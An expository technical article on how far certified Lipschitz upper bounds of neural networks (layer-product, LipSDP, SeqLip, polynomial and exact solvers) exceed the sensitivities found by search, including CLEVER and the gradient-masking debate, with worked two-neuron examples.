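# How far certified Lipschitz bounds of neural networks lie above the sensitivity that can be found

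## The Lipschitz constant, its upper and lower bounds, and the ratio between them

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input starts and whichever way it moves. The idea applies to any function with a defined distance between any two inputs and between any two outputs.

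The Lipschitz constant of a neural network measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input. Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a small Lipschitz constant rules this out within a distance that one can calculate. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the function from the input to the full list of scores, no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the answer. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derive this result in their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Control engineers use the constant as an upper bound on how strongly a neural controller can react when they check that a machine and its controller stay stable together.

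Researchers know of no efficient way to compute the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary network, so they bound it from above and below. A *certified upper bound*, or certificate, is a number proved to be at least the Lipschitz constant. An *attainable lower bound* is a sensitivity that the network reaches at some input or between some pair of inputs, so it is at most the constant. Guarantees rely on the upper bound, so a certificate ten times too large shrinks the guaranteed distance tenfold.

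### The definition and the Jacobian formula

For a function $f$ that takes a list of $n$ numbers to a list of $m$ numbers, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The ratio of output change to input change for any pair of inputs is a lower bound on $L$, but a proof of an upper bound must cover every pair.

Derivatives give a second route to the same number. The Jacobian of $f$ at $x$, written $D_xf$, is the matrix of all partial derivatives, and it describes how $f$ responds to very small changes around $x$. Its operator norm, which for ordinary Euclidean distance equals its largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from a theorem that goes back to Hans Rademacher: a Lipschitz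 function has a derivative almost everywhere, and

$$L(f) = \sup_x \|D_xf\|_2 .$$

On a convex region, such as a ball or the whole space, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the supremum of its Jacobian norm. The constant is at least this large because the Jacobian's stretch at a point is the limit of ratios between nearby pairs. It is no larger because, along the straight segment from $x$ to $y$, each small output change is at most the supremum times the step length, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance from $x$ to $y$. The region must be convex so that the segment stays inside it. For example, a function that is 0 on the interval from −2 to −1 and 10 on the interval from 1 to 2 has zero derivative on both pieces, but the pair −1 and 1 gives a ratio of 5.

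A feedforward network repeats two steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and then an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The coordinates are the neurons, and the value that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by 0. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ the chain rule gives

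$$D_xf = W_K\,S_{K-1}\,W_{K-1}\cdots S_1\,W_1 ,$$

where each $S_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation functions in layer $k$ at the input $x$. With ReLU every slope is 1 (the neuron is on) or 0 (it is off), and the record of which neurons are on and which are off is the *activation pattern*. All inputs that share a pattern share a Jacobian. A ReLU network therefore cuts its input space into finitely many regions with one linear map on each, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the maps that belong to some region.

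### Norms and regions

A Lipschitz constant depends on the distance used at the input and at the output. Work on classifiers often uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change in any one coordinate, as well as the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ distance. The same function can have very different constants under the two. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The function that adds up all the pixels has constant 28 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 784 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the function that returns one pixel has constant 1 in both.

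*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for converting between norms. For a single output, an $\ell_2$ bound times the square root of the number of inputs is a valid $\ell_\infty$ bound. The rule is exact for the pixel sum, whose $\ell_2$ constant of 28 becomes 28 times 28, or 784. For the single pixel it gives 28, although the true constant is 1. Conversion can therefore add looseness to a certificate that has nothing to do with the network.

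The Lipschitz constant also depends on the region of inputs considered. A *global* constant covers every possible input, while a *local* constant covers only a stated region, such as a ball around one image. Some functions have only local constants. Luo and colleagues point out that self-attention, the core layer of the transformer networks behind language models, is one of them, because its sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs grow.

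If no pre-activation of a ReLU network is exactly zero at an input, a small enough ball around that input contains a single activation pattern, and the local constant is the norm of one matrix. Certificates for larger balls first bound the range of each pre-activation over the ball, then sort the neurons into always on, always off and undecided (could be either). More neurons become undecided as the ball grows. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) treats local and global bounds as different in kind because methods that propagate ranges become uninformative on large domains.

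### Why nobody computes the constant directly

The maximum is over a finite set of activation patterns, but $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ of them. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and so two weight matrices, is at most a given number. A fast method for this problem would therefore yield fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

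The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of maximizing $\sum_i (h_i\cdot s)^2$ for given vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, where each entry of $s$ lies between 0 and 1. It constructs a network whose first weight matrix has the vectors $h_i$ as its columns and whose second is a single row of ones. If the hidden neurons have slopes $s$, the network's Jacobian is the row $(h_1\cdot s,\dots,h_n\cdot s)$, and its squared length is the sum to maximize. This sum is a convex function of $s$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where each $s_i$ is 0 or 1. Each corner is an activation pattern, and because the first matrix has full rank, every pattern occurs for some input. The squared Lipschitz constant of the network therefore equals the maximum in the original problem.

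Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result of Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis that the constant is inapproximable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logical problems need exponential time. These results concern the worst case, so a method may still succeed on particular small networks, and a certified bound may still be close to the true constant.

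### The gap ratio

Write $U$ for a certified upper bound, $L$ for the true constant and $\ell$ for an attainable lower bound. The *gap ratio* is $U/\ell$. Since $\ell \le L \le U$, it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when both bounds are exact. It splits into two factors:

$$\frac{U}{\ell} = \frac{U}{L}\times\frac{L}{\ell}.$$

The gap ratio is the product of the slack in the certificate and the slack in the search. Neither factor can be less than 1, so neither can exceed the gap ratio. If the gap ratio is 1.1, the certified bound is at most 10 percent above the true Lipschitz constant. A gap ratio of 1,000 proves very little about the certificate, because a poor search could account for most of the ratio.

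Working out how much of the gap comes from the upper bound and how much from the search requires a good estimate of the true constant, which is possible when the input has very few dimensions. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on synthetic data with two input coordinates, where a fine grid over the plane comes close to the true maximum. For their four-layer network, the product of the layers' norms was 33.04. The highest sensitivity found was 4.55 with simulated annealing, a randomized search, and 6.56 with the grid. The gap ratio using the annealing result is 7.3. If the grid value is close to the true constant, the norm product overestimates it by a factor of about 5.0 and annealing underestimates it by a factor of about 1.4.

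The ratio is also misleading when the upper and lower bounds measure different quantities. Papers often compare a global upper bound with a lower bound found by searching near test images. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$ has global constant 1 but is zero for all pixel values between 0 and 1, so a search there returns 0 and the ratio is infinite, although each number is exact for its own domain. If the two bounds use different norms, the ratio can even fall below 1. For the sum of 784 pixels, the $\ell_2$ constant is 28 and the $\ell_\infty$ constant is 784, so dividing the first by the second gives 1/28.

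Differences in the output are easier to overlook. One bound may refer to the full list of class scores and the other to the margin between two of them. The margin's Lipschitz constant can be up to $\sqrt2$ times that of the scores, which is the source of the $\sqrt2$ in the guarantee for classifiers. It can also be much smaller, and it is zero if the two scores always change by the same amount. Some networks end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, where earlier work had used 1, so the sensitivity of the probabilities is at most half that of the scores. A gap ratio is meaningful only when the certificate and the search use the same region, pair of norms and output.

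### The layer-product bound

The cheapest certificate rests on one fact about compositions. If one function magnifies changes by at most $a$ and the next by at most $b$, the two in sequence magnify by at most $ab$. An affine layer has a constant equal to the largest singular value of its weight matrix, its bias plays no part, and ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so

$$L(f) \le \|W_K\|_2\,\|W_{K-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2 .$$

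This is the *layer-product bound*, also called the naive, trivial or multiplicative bound. Scaman and Virmaux extended it to any program that software can differentiate, under the name AutoLip. For plain feedforward networks, AutoLip reduces to the layer product. Where a network has parallel branches, AutoLip adds their contributions.

Power iteration, the usual method for computing a matrix's largest singular value, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction of greatest stretch. Its estimate approaches the singular value from below, so stopping early gives too small a norm, and the product is then no longer a strict certificate. The constant used for an activation function can instead be too large, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, with constant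 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that its exact constant is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 inflates the product by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.

### Certificates from activation slopes

Sharper certificates keep some information about the activation functions. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all have slopes between 0 and 1. One can therefore drop the requirement that the slopes come from an actual input and let each of them take any value in that interval:

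$$L(f) \le \max_{\text{all slopes in }[0,1]} \|W_K\,S_{K-1}\cdots S_1\,W_1\|_2 .$$

Call the right-hand side the *relaxed maximum*. An example adapted from Kuang and colleagues shows what it gains. Let $f(x)=\varphi(4x)-\varphi(3x)$ for some activation function $\varphi$. If the slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best bound would be 4 + 3 = 7, and the layer-product bound is a little worse, at about 7.07. Slopes that cannot be negative bring the bound down to 4, because the second term can then only subtract from the first. (With $\varphi$ = ReLU the true constant is 1.)

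The relaxed maximum is hard to compute in general, and the methods differ in how they bound it from above. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, splits it into one factor for each activation layer and maximizes each factor separately. For layers of up to about 20 ReLU neurons, they can try every on-off combination. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which came within 1 percent of the optimum wherever they could check. But a greedy search can miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate rather than a certified bound, and Fazlyab and colleagues object that it may underestimate the constant.

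**LipSDP**, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the search by a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem over matrices that standard software can solve to its global optimum. Their starting point is that the slope condition is equivalent to a quadratic inequality. Compare two inputs, and let $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta z_i$ be the changes before and after the activation function of neuron $i$. A slope between 0 and 1 means that $\Delta z_i$ has the same sign as $\Delta v_i$ and is no larger in size, which is the same as

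$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge 0 .$$

For one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\varphi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, with slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the method looks for a number $\rho$ and a diagonal matrix $T$ with non-negative entries such that

$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\,W_1^\top T W_1-\rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\,W_1^\top T\\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T W_1 & -2T+W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

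The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Whenever the condition holds, $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the program searches for the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies it.

A short calculation shows why. Set $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, and multiply the matrix from both sides by the stacked vector of the input change $\Delta x$ and the activation change $\Delta z$. The condition becomes

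$$\|W_2\Delta z\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - 2\sum_i T_{ii}\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i).$$

The left side is the squared change in the output. Every term of the sum is non-negative by the slope inequality, so the output change is at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the input change. The solver chooses the entries of $T$, which weight the neurons' inequalities. The biases cancel in the differences, so they do not appear in the matrix.

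Deeper networks need a larger matrix that stacks all hidden layers, and computation time becomes the obstacle. With one free weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Their faster variant, LipSDP-Layer, uses one weight per layer and gives looser bounds. They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which was intended to be more accurate and adds terms to $T$ that couple pairs of neurons, but it turned out to be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows the cosine function between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, where the steepest slope is about 1. With the coupling terms, the matrix condition holds for every positive $\rho$, so the program would certify a constant of almost zero.

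The error is in the coupling inequality, which treats two different neurons as two points on one curve. Suppose that one ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first pre-activation rises by more, but only the second neuron's output changes, so the difference between the output changes has the opposite sign to the difference between the input changes. The coupling inequality wrongly excludes this case. Results from LipSDP-Network are therefore not certificates. The condition above uses the corrected form, in which $T$ is diagonal.

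Valid constraints that link neurons do exist for ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives a larger family of them and tests it on a small two-layer network, which it describes as an academic example. The semidefinite bound falls by about 6 percent, from 1.2528 to 1.1817.

The **polynomial bound** uses algebra to bound the same maximum. For a network with a single output, the rate at which the output changes along a unit-length input direction $v$ is a polynomial in the activation slopes $s_i$ and the coordinates of $v$, because the chain rule only multiplies and adds. The method certifies that this polynomial never exceeds a number $c$ by writing $c$ minus the polynomial as a sum of clearly non-negative terms, such as products of $s_i$ and $1-s_i$. Allowing more complicated terms can tighten the bound but makes the optimization problem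 larger.

Fabian Latorre and co-authors introduced the approach in 2020 as LipOpt. Kuang and colleagues summarize it as a quadratic problem followed by a semidefinite relaxation. According to *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), a later extension covers ReLU networks through polynomial conditions on the derivative. One such pair of conditions is $s(s-1)=0$ and $(s-\tfrac12)\,v\ge0$, where $s$ is the neuron's slope and $v$ now stands for its pre-activation. These conditions make the slope 1 when $v$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which ties the slopes to actual inputs.

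### Exact solvers

An **exact solver** keeps that tie in full. For a ReLU network, it introduces one yes-or-no variable per neuron, adds linear constraints that force each variable to agree with the sign of the neuron's pre-activation, and maximizes the norm of the resulting Jacobian over all inputs in a region. The usual method is branch and bound, which fixes one neuron as on or off, computes a quick upper bound for each of the two cases, and discards any case whose bound falls below a sensitivity already found. In the worst case, the number of cases it has to visit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If the solver runs out of time, the highest remaining upper bound and the best sensitivity so far are still valid, so their ratio can still be computed.

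Luo and colleagues describe LipMIP, an exact solver by Jordan and Dimakis that works on bounded regions in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Kuang and colleagues list later exact solvers that use quadratic constraints or branch and bound, including a 2026 method that uses a semidefinite program inside an exponential-time search.

### Two networks worked by hand

Two small networks illustrate these methods. Each has one input, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The first computes the absolute value, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the second computes the identity, $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. They share the first weight matrix, the column $(1,-1)^\top$. The second weight matrix is the row $(1,1)$ for the absolute value and $(1,-1)$ for the identity. All three matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product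 bound is 2 for both networks.

For LipSDP, take $T=tI$, the same weight $t$ on both neurons. The absolute-value network gives

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-\rho & t & -t\\ t & 1-2t & 1\\ -t & 1 & 1-2t\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix condition separates along two directions in the space of neurons. Along $(1,1)$, where both activations change together, it becomes $2-2t\le0$, so $t\ge1$. Along $(1,-1)$, the direction in which the first layer changes the neurons' inputs, it becomes $\rho\ge t$. The smallest squared bound $\rho$ is therefore 1, and LipSDP returns the exact constant.

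In the identity network the second layer reads the direction $(1,-1)$, the same one that the first layer feeds. The condition along $(1,1)$ then holds for any $t\ge 0$, and the condition along $(1,-1)$ becomes $\rho\,(2t-2)\ge2t^2$ with $t>1$, or

$$\rho\ge\frac{t^2}{t-1}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=2$, where it equals 4. LipSDP returns $\sqrt4=2$, no better than the layer-product bound and twice the truth.

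The difference comes from how the slopes combine. The derivative of the absolute-value network is $s_1-s_2$, whose size never exceeds 1 when both slopes lie in $[0,1]$, so the relaxation adds no looseness. The derivative of the identity network is $s_1+s_2$, which reaches 2 when both neurons are on. The semidefinite program admits that pattern, but no input produces it, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. The polynomial bound built on slopes alone has the same problem. For the identity network, $2-s_1-s_2=(1-s_1)+(1-s_2)$ proves a bound of 2, and no smaller bound holds for the polynomial with slopes in $[0,1]$. An exact solver would consider only the patterns that occur, with one neuron on for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs, each with slope 1.

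The NP-hardness reduction uses a full-rank first weight matrix so that every activation pattern occurs. Here two neurons share one input, so two of the four patterns never occur on any interval.

No choice of $T$ lets LipSDP certify a bound below 2 for the identity network. Its condition does not involve the biases, so any bound it gives must also hold for networks with the same weights and different biases. One such network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-x)$, which has a bias of $\delta>0$ on the second neuron. Between 0 and $\delta$ both neurons are on, and the slope is 2. The same argument applies to every set of constraints that refers only to differences between two inputs, including larger sets designed for ReLU.

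The norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which some comparisons use as a "naive lower bound" on the Lipschitz constant, is not a valid lower bound for ReLU networks. For the identity network it is 2, twice the true constant, and for the absolute-value network it is 0. The norm corresponds to every activation having slope 1, which the relaxation permits but the network may never reach. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that the true constants lie near this norm because their certificates closely match it. A certificate close to the norm is close to the best that slope information alone can give, but it may still be far above the Lipschitz constant.

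| Quantity | Absolute-value network | Identity network |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Layer-product bound | 2 | 2 |
| Relaxed maximum, slopes free in [0,1] | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 |
| Norm of the multiplied weight matrices | 0 | 2 |

If software assigns ReLU a slope of 1 at exactly zero, the chain rule gives the identity network a derivative of 2 there, a sensitivity that no pair of inputs produces. Assigning a slope of 0 gives a derivative of 0. Luo and colleagues warn that such conventions introduce errors, and report that LipMIP instead allows every slope in $[0,1]$ at a kink. They state that the resulting set of derivatives equals the Clarke subdifferential, the standard generalized derivative for functions with kinks. This equality requires a condition on the network, because it fails for the identity network. Both of that network's neurons have their kink at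 the same input, so allowing every slope there produces all values from 0 to 2, while the generalized derivative is 1.

Adding the small bias $\delta$ raises the true constant from 1 to 2, however small $\delta$ is, although it changes the function's output by at most $\delta$. LipSDP returns 2 with or without the bias. A search over random pairs of inputs finds a ratio close to 1 for both networks, unless both points of a pair fall within the narrow interval. The gap ratio is then about 2 for both networks, due entirely to a loose certificate in the network without the bias and to a loose search result in the network with it.

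## Finding lower bounds by search, and what a search can miss

Searches for a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant differ in which inputs they try and how much computation each one takes. The largest value any of them finds is a valid lower bound, but it is harder to tell how close that value is to the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove the inapproximability result from the previous section for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to network size.

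The function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

shows how several searches succeed or fail. Its slope is 2 for $x$ between −1 and 1, and 1 everywhere else. It is the identity network with a small bias from the previous section, except that the steep interval now has length 2 and its centre at zero. The layer-product bound is 2, which is also the true constant, so any gap between the two bounds comes from the search.

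### Jacobian norms at data points and random points

The simplest search computes the Jacobian norm at every training or test input and keeps the largest. For a network with one output, this takes one forward and one backward pass per input. With several outputs, power iteration can estimate the norm, and it can be stopped early because the stretch along any one direction is already a valid lower bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses a bound of this kind for the region where the data lie. The example function has a slope of 1 outside the interval from −1 to 1, so if all the data points lie there, the search finds only half the true constant.

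Scaman and Virmaux compared this search with simulated annealing and with a grid on the two-input ReLU networks from the previous section, which they trained on 15,000 synthetic points.

| Layers | Largest norm over the data | Simulated annealing | Grid over the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 5.27 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 |

Searching over the data points gave between 59 and 95 percent of the grid value. Annealing did worse than the data points on three of the four networks, and on the deepest it gave only a third of the grid value. On convolutional networks for MNIST digits, however, annealing beat the data points at every depth, by factors from 1.3 to 2.8. Nobody knows the true constants of those larger networks, and Scaman and Virmaux suspect that even the annealing values are too low. Since neither search is reliably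 better, it makes sense to run both and keep the larger number, which is still a valid lower bound.

Random sampling evaluates the gradient at points drawn from the region of interest instead of at data points. Jordan and Dimakis measured how much sampling misses by comparing the largest gradient norm over randomly selected test points with the true Lipschitz constants of small networks, which they computed with their exact solver, LipMIP. For networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the sampled value was 42 percent below the true constant on $\ell_\infty$ balls of size 0.1. For networks with ten inputs and synthetic data, it was 33 percent below the true constant on the unit cube. Sampling took about 0.3 seconds in both cases, while the exact solver averaged 69 seconds on the first task and 39 seconds on the second. With these lower bounds, even a certificate equal to the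 true constant would have a gap ratio of 1.7 on the first task and 1.5 on the second.

The shortfall can be much larger when a network has many inputs. If the steepest region fills a fraction $p$ of the volume, $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, and an even chance of hitting it takes about $0.7/p$ samples. If the region spans half the range of each input coordinate, then with ten inputs it fills 1/1,024 of the volume, and about 710 samples give even odds. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it fills a fraction of about $10^{-236}$, and no feasible number of samples will hit it. Grids have the same problem, and Scaman and Virmaux recommend them only for about five inputs or fewer.

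The false derivatives at ReLU kinks, described in the previous section, can push a Jacobian-based value above the true constant. This can happen even when ReLU is assigned a slope of 0 at zero, as in PyTorch. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity written as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for which PyTorch returns a derivative of 2 at $x=0$ instead of 1. They prove that the error cannot occur when the neurons' kinks are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two kinks at one point on a line. Almost every choice of weights and biases meets this condition, but a network with no biases and more neurons than inputs never does, because all its kinks pass through the origin. A search can guard against the error by moving its best point slightly and recomputing the norm.

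### Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm

Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm, starting from a data point, fails on ReLU networks because the norm is constant inside each linear region and jumps at the borders. At $x=3$ the example function has slope 1, as it does at 2.9 and 3.1. The derivative of the slope is therefore zero, and ascent has no direction to follow, although the steep interval is only two units away. Scaman and Virmaux rule out first-order methods for this reason and use annealing, which proposes random moves and needs no derivative.

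Smooth activation functions such as tanh do give an ascent direction, but the signal can be very weak. At a pre-activation of 10, the slope of tanh is about $8\times10^{-9}$ and its rate of change is similarly small, so a neuron that would matter a great deal near zero contributes almost nothing to the direction. Even where the signal is strong, ascent may stop at a local maximum, so the search needs many starting points.

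### Secant search

A *secant search* changes two inputs at once and maximizes the ratio between the change in output and the distance between them. Kuang and colleagues maximize

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=10^{-8}.$$

Their procedure draws $x$ and $y$ from the training data, improves the pair with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses past gradients to estimate curvature, and keeps the largest value from twenty runs. The small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and makes the quotient slightly too small, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Kuang and colleagues print an inequality that places the Lipschitz constant below the value found, but the ratio for an actual pair can never exceed the constant. In their tables, they correctly use the value as a lower bound to judge how loose their certificates are after training.

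The ratio usually varies with the two points even when the slope at each is locally constant. In the example, a pair with $x<-1$ and $y>1$ has the ratio

$$\frac{f(y)-f(x)}{y-x}=1+\frac{2}{y-x}.$$

The pair −2 and 2 has a ratio of 1.5. Moving the points closer together raises the ratio, so the optimizer pulls them inward until they reach −1 and 1, where the ratio is 2, the true constant. But a pair on the same side, such as 2 and 3, has a ratio of 1, and no small move raises it. If half the training data lie on each side, a random pair straddles the interval half the time, and the probability that twenty runs all fail is about one in a million, but if all the data lie above 1, every run fails.

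A little extra computation can sometimes improve the lower bound from a secant search. The ratio for a pair of points is at most the largest Jacobian norm on the segment between them, so somewhere on the segment the norm is at least nearly as large as the ratio. On the segment from −2 to 2, the slope is 2 for half the length and 1 for the other half, so the ratio is 1.5, and a single gradient at the midpoint raises the bound to 2.

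Rounding can make the ratio too high when the two points are very close together. In single precision, outputs near 10 have rounding errors of about one millionth. If the points are one ten-millionth apart, this error alone produces a ratio of about 10, and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ does little to reduce it. Recomputing the final ratio in double precision removes most of this risk.

Kuang and colleagues argue for starting the search from pairs of training points because they expect the steepest change to lie on a segment between two of them. Fitting the data forces the output to change between training points, while their penalty pushes slopes down everywhere. This reasoning depends on the penalty. Without it, nothing limits the slope in regions far from the data, and a search that starts at the data may never reach those regions.

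### CLEVER and the gradient-masking objection

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, tries to correct for the steep points that sampling misses. Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors introduced it in 2018 to estimate how far an image can move before a classifier changes its answer. It works on the margin $g$, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, within a ball of radius $R$ around an image $x_0$. The method draws many batches of random points from the ball, computes the gradient norm of $g$ at each point, and keeps the largest norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these batch maxima. The chance that a maximum is at most $y$ under this distribution is

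$$G(y)=\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\right)\quad\text{for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\ \text{for } y\ge a.$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this shape for large batches from a distribution with a finite upper end and a regular enough tail. The fitted end point $a$ estimates the local Lipschitz constant, and the CLEVER score is $\min(g(x_0)/a,\,R)$.

The largest gradient norm in the samples would be a valid lower bound. CLEVER extrapolates beyond it, so its estimate is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound, because the samples may miss a small steep region. Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimate was 37 percent below the true constant on the handwritten digits and 28 percent above it on the synthetic task. On the digits, CLEVER took about 21 seconds, roughly sixty times as long as random sampling, and came only five percentage points closer to the true constant.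 Dividing a certificate by a CLEVER estimate therefore does not give a gap ratio. With an estimate 28 percent too high, an exact certificate would produce a ratio of 0.78.

Within months of CLEVER's publication, Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample uses gradient masking, in which a defence makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker. It rounds the inputs of a sensitive network $g$ with the staircase function $h(x)=\lceil cx\rceil/c$. With $c=255$, this only reduces each pixel to 8 bits. The combined function $g(h(x))$ is flat except at the jumps, so the gradients at random samples are zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it a high robustness score, although it is about as easy to fool as before.

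The staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER's theory covers only functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that fills a fraction $\delta$ of the step. The ramps have slope $1/\delta$, so as $\delta$ shrinks, the true constant grows, while the chance that a random point lands on a ramp, where the gradient is non-zero, falls towards zero.

The ramps must be extremely narrow for a real run of CLEVER to miss them. A run of 200 batches with 1,024 points each on a 784-pixel image samples about 160 million pixel values. To keep nearly all of them off the ramps, $\delta$ has to be well below one in 160 million. Each ramp is then narrower than the distance between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, so the function behaves on a computer as a staircase. Goodfellow's second argument is that every function a digital computer evaluates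 is either constant or moves in jumps, so none meets CLEVER's assumptions exactly. A sigmoid neuron far from zero can have a gradient that the computer rounds to zero, and CLEVER does not detect this.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They write that CLEVER avoids saturation at the output by using the raw class scores rather than the probabilities, and that sampling many random points helps it escape small regions with masked gradients. For staircases and similar input transformations, they add a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It applies $h$ when computing the output but treats $h$ as the identity when computing the gradient, so each sample contributes the gradient of $g$ at the rounded input. They also state that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input.

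They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer image classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images. For the closest rival class, the average score was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. An attack needed an average change of 0.206 to switch the network's answer to that class. Masking would have raised the scores, but with BPDA they fell by 19 to 28 percent across all rival classes tested.

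The reply covers only transformations that the user knows about, so the complaint about silent failures still stands. BPDA works only where someone has identified the masking step, and using raw scores does not help with saturated neurons inside the network. The corrected number also estimates the sensitivity of $g$. This may be more useful to someone who worries about attacks, but it is not a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network as built, which is infinite because of the staircase.

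### False upper bounds from greedy SeqLip

A search can also be used to estimate an upper bound, but if it misses the maximum, the estimate may be too low to be a valid bound. The greedy version of SeqLip from the previous section has this weakness, because it uses gradient ascent on the activation slopes and can stop at a local maximum below the global one.

Even with two neurons, SeqLip's search can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant. The function $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope 3 for positive $x$ and −4 for negative $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. SeqLip treats the slopes of the two ReLUs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, as free variables between 0 and 1 and maximizes $|3s_1-4s_2|$. An ascent that starts where $3s_1$ is larger than $4s_2$ turns the first neuron fully on and the second fully off, then stops at 3 because any small change from there lowers the value.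 The reported upper bound of 3 is below the true constant, and a classifier's guaranteed distance based on it would be a third too long. Trying all four on-off patterns gives the correct value, 4.

Scaman and Virmaux found that the greedy search came within 0.01 percent of the exact SeqLip value on their two-input networks. For the ten-layer network, the search gave 2,463.36 and the exact value was 2,463.44. This comparison isn't possible for the large layers where the greedy search is needed, because the exact value can't be computed. In their largest tests, on MNIST convolutional networks and AlexNet, an early image classifier, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can only make a factor smaller. Their AlexNet figure of 5.45 million is therefore at most the exact SeqLip value, and they call it an approximation of an upper bound.

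In practice, SeqLip's estimate is often well above the true Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis label SeqLip a heuristic. In their tests it took about 0.02 seconds and gave about twice the true constant, so a 1 percent error from its greedy search would not have brought the estimate below the true value. But this margin comes from other parts of the method and varies from network to network, so it does not prove that the estimate is an upper bound.

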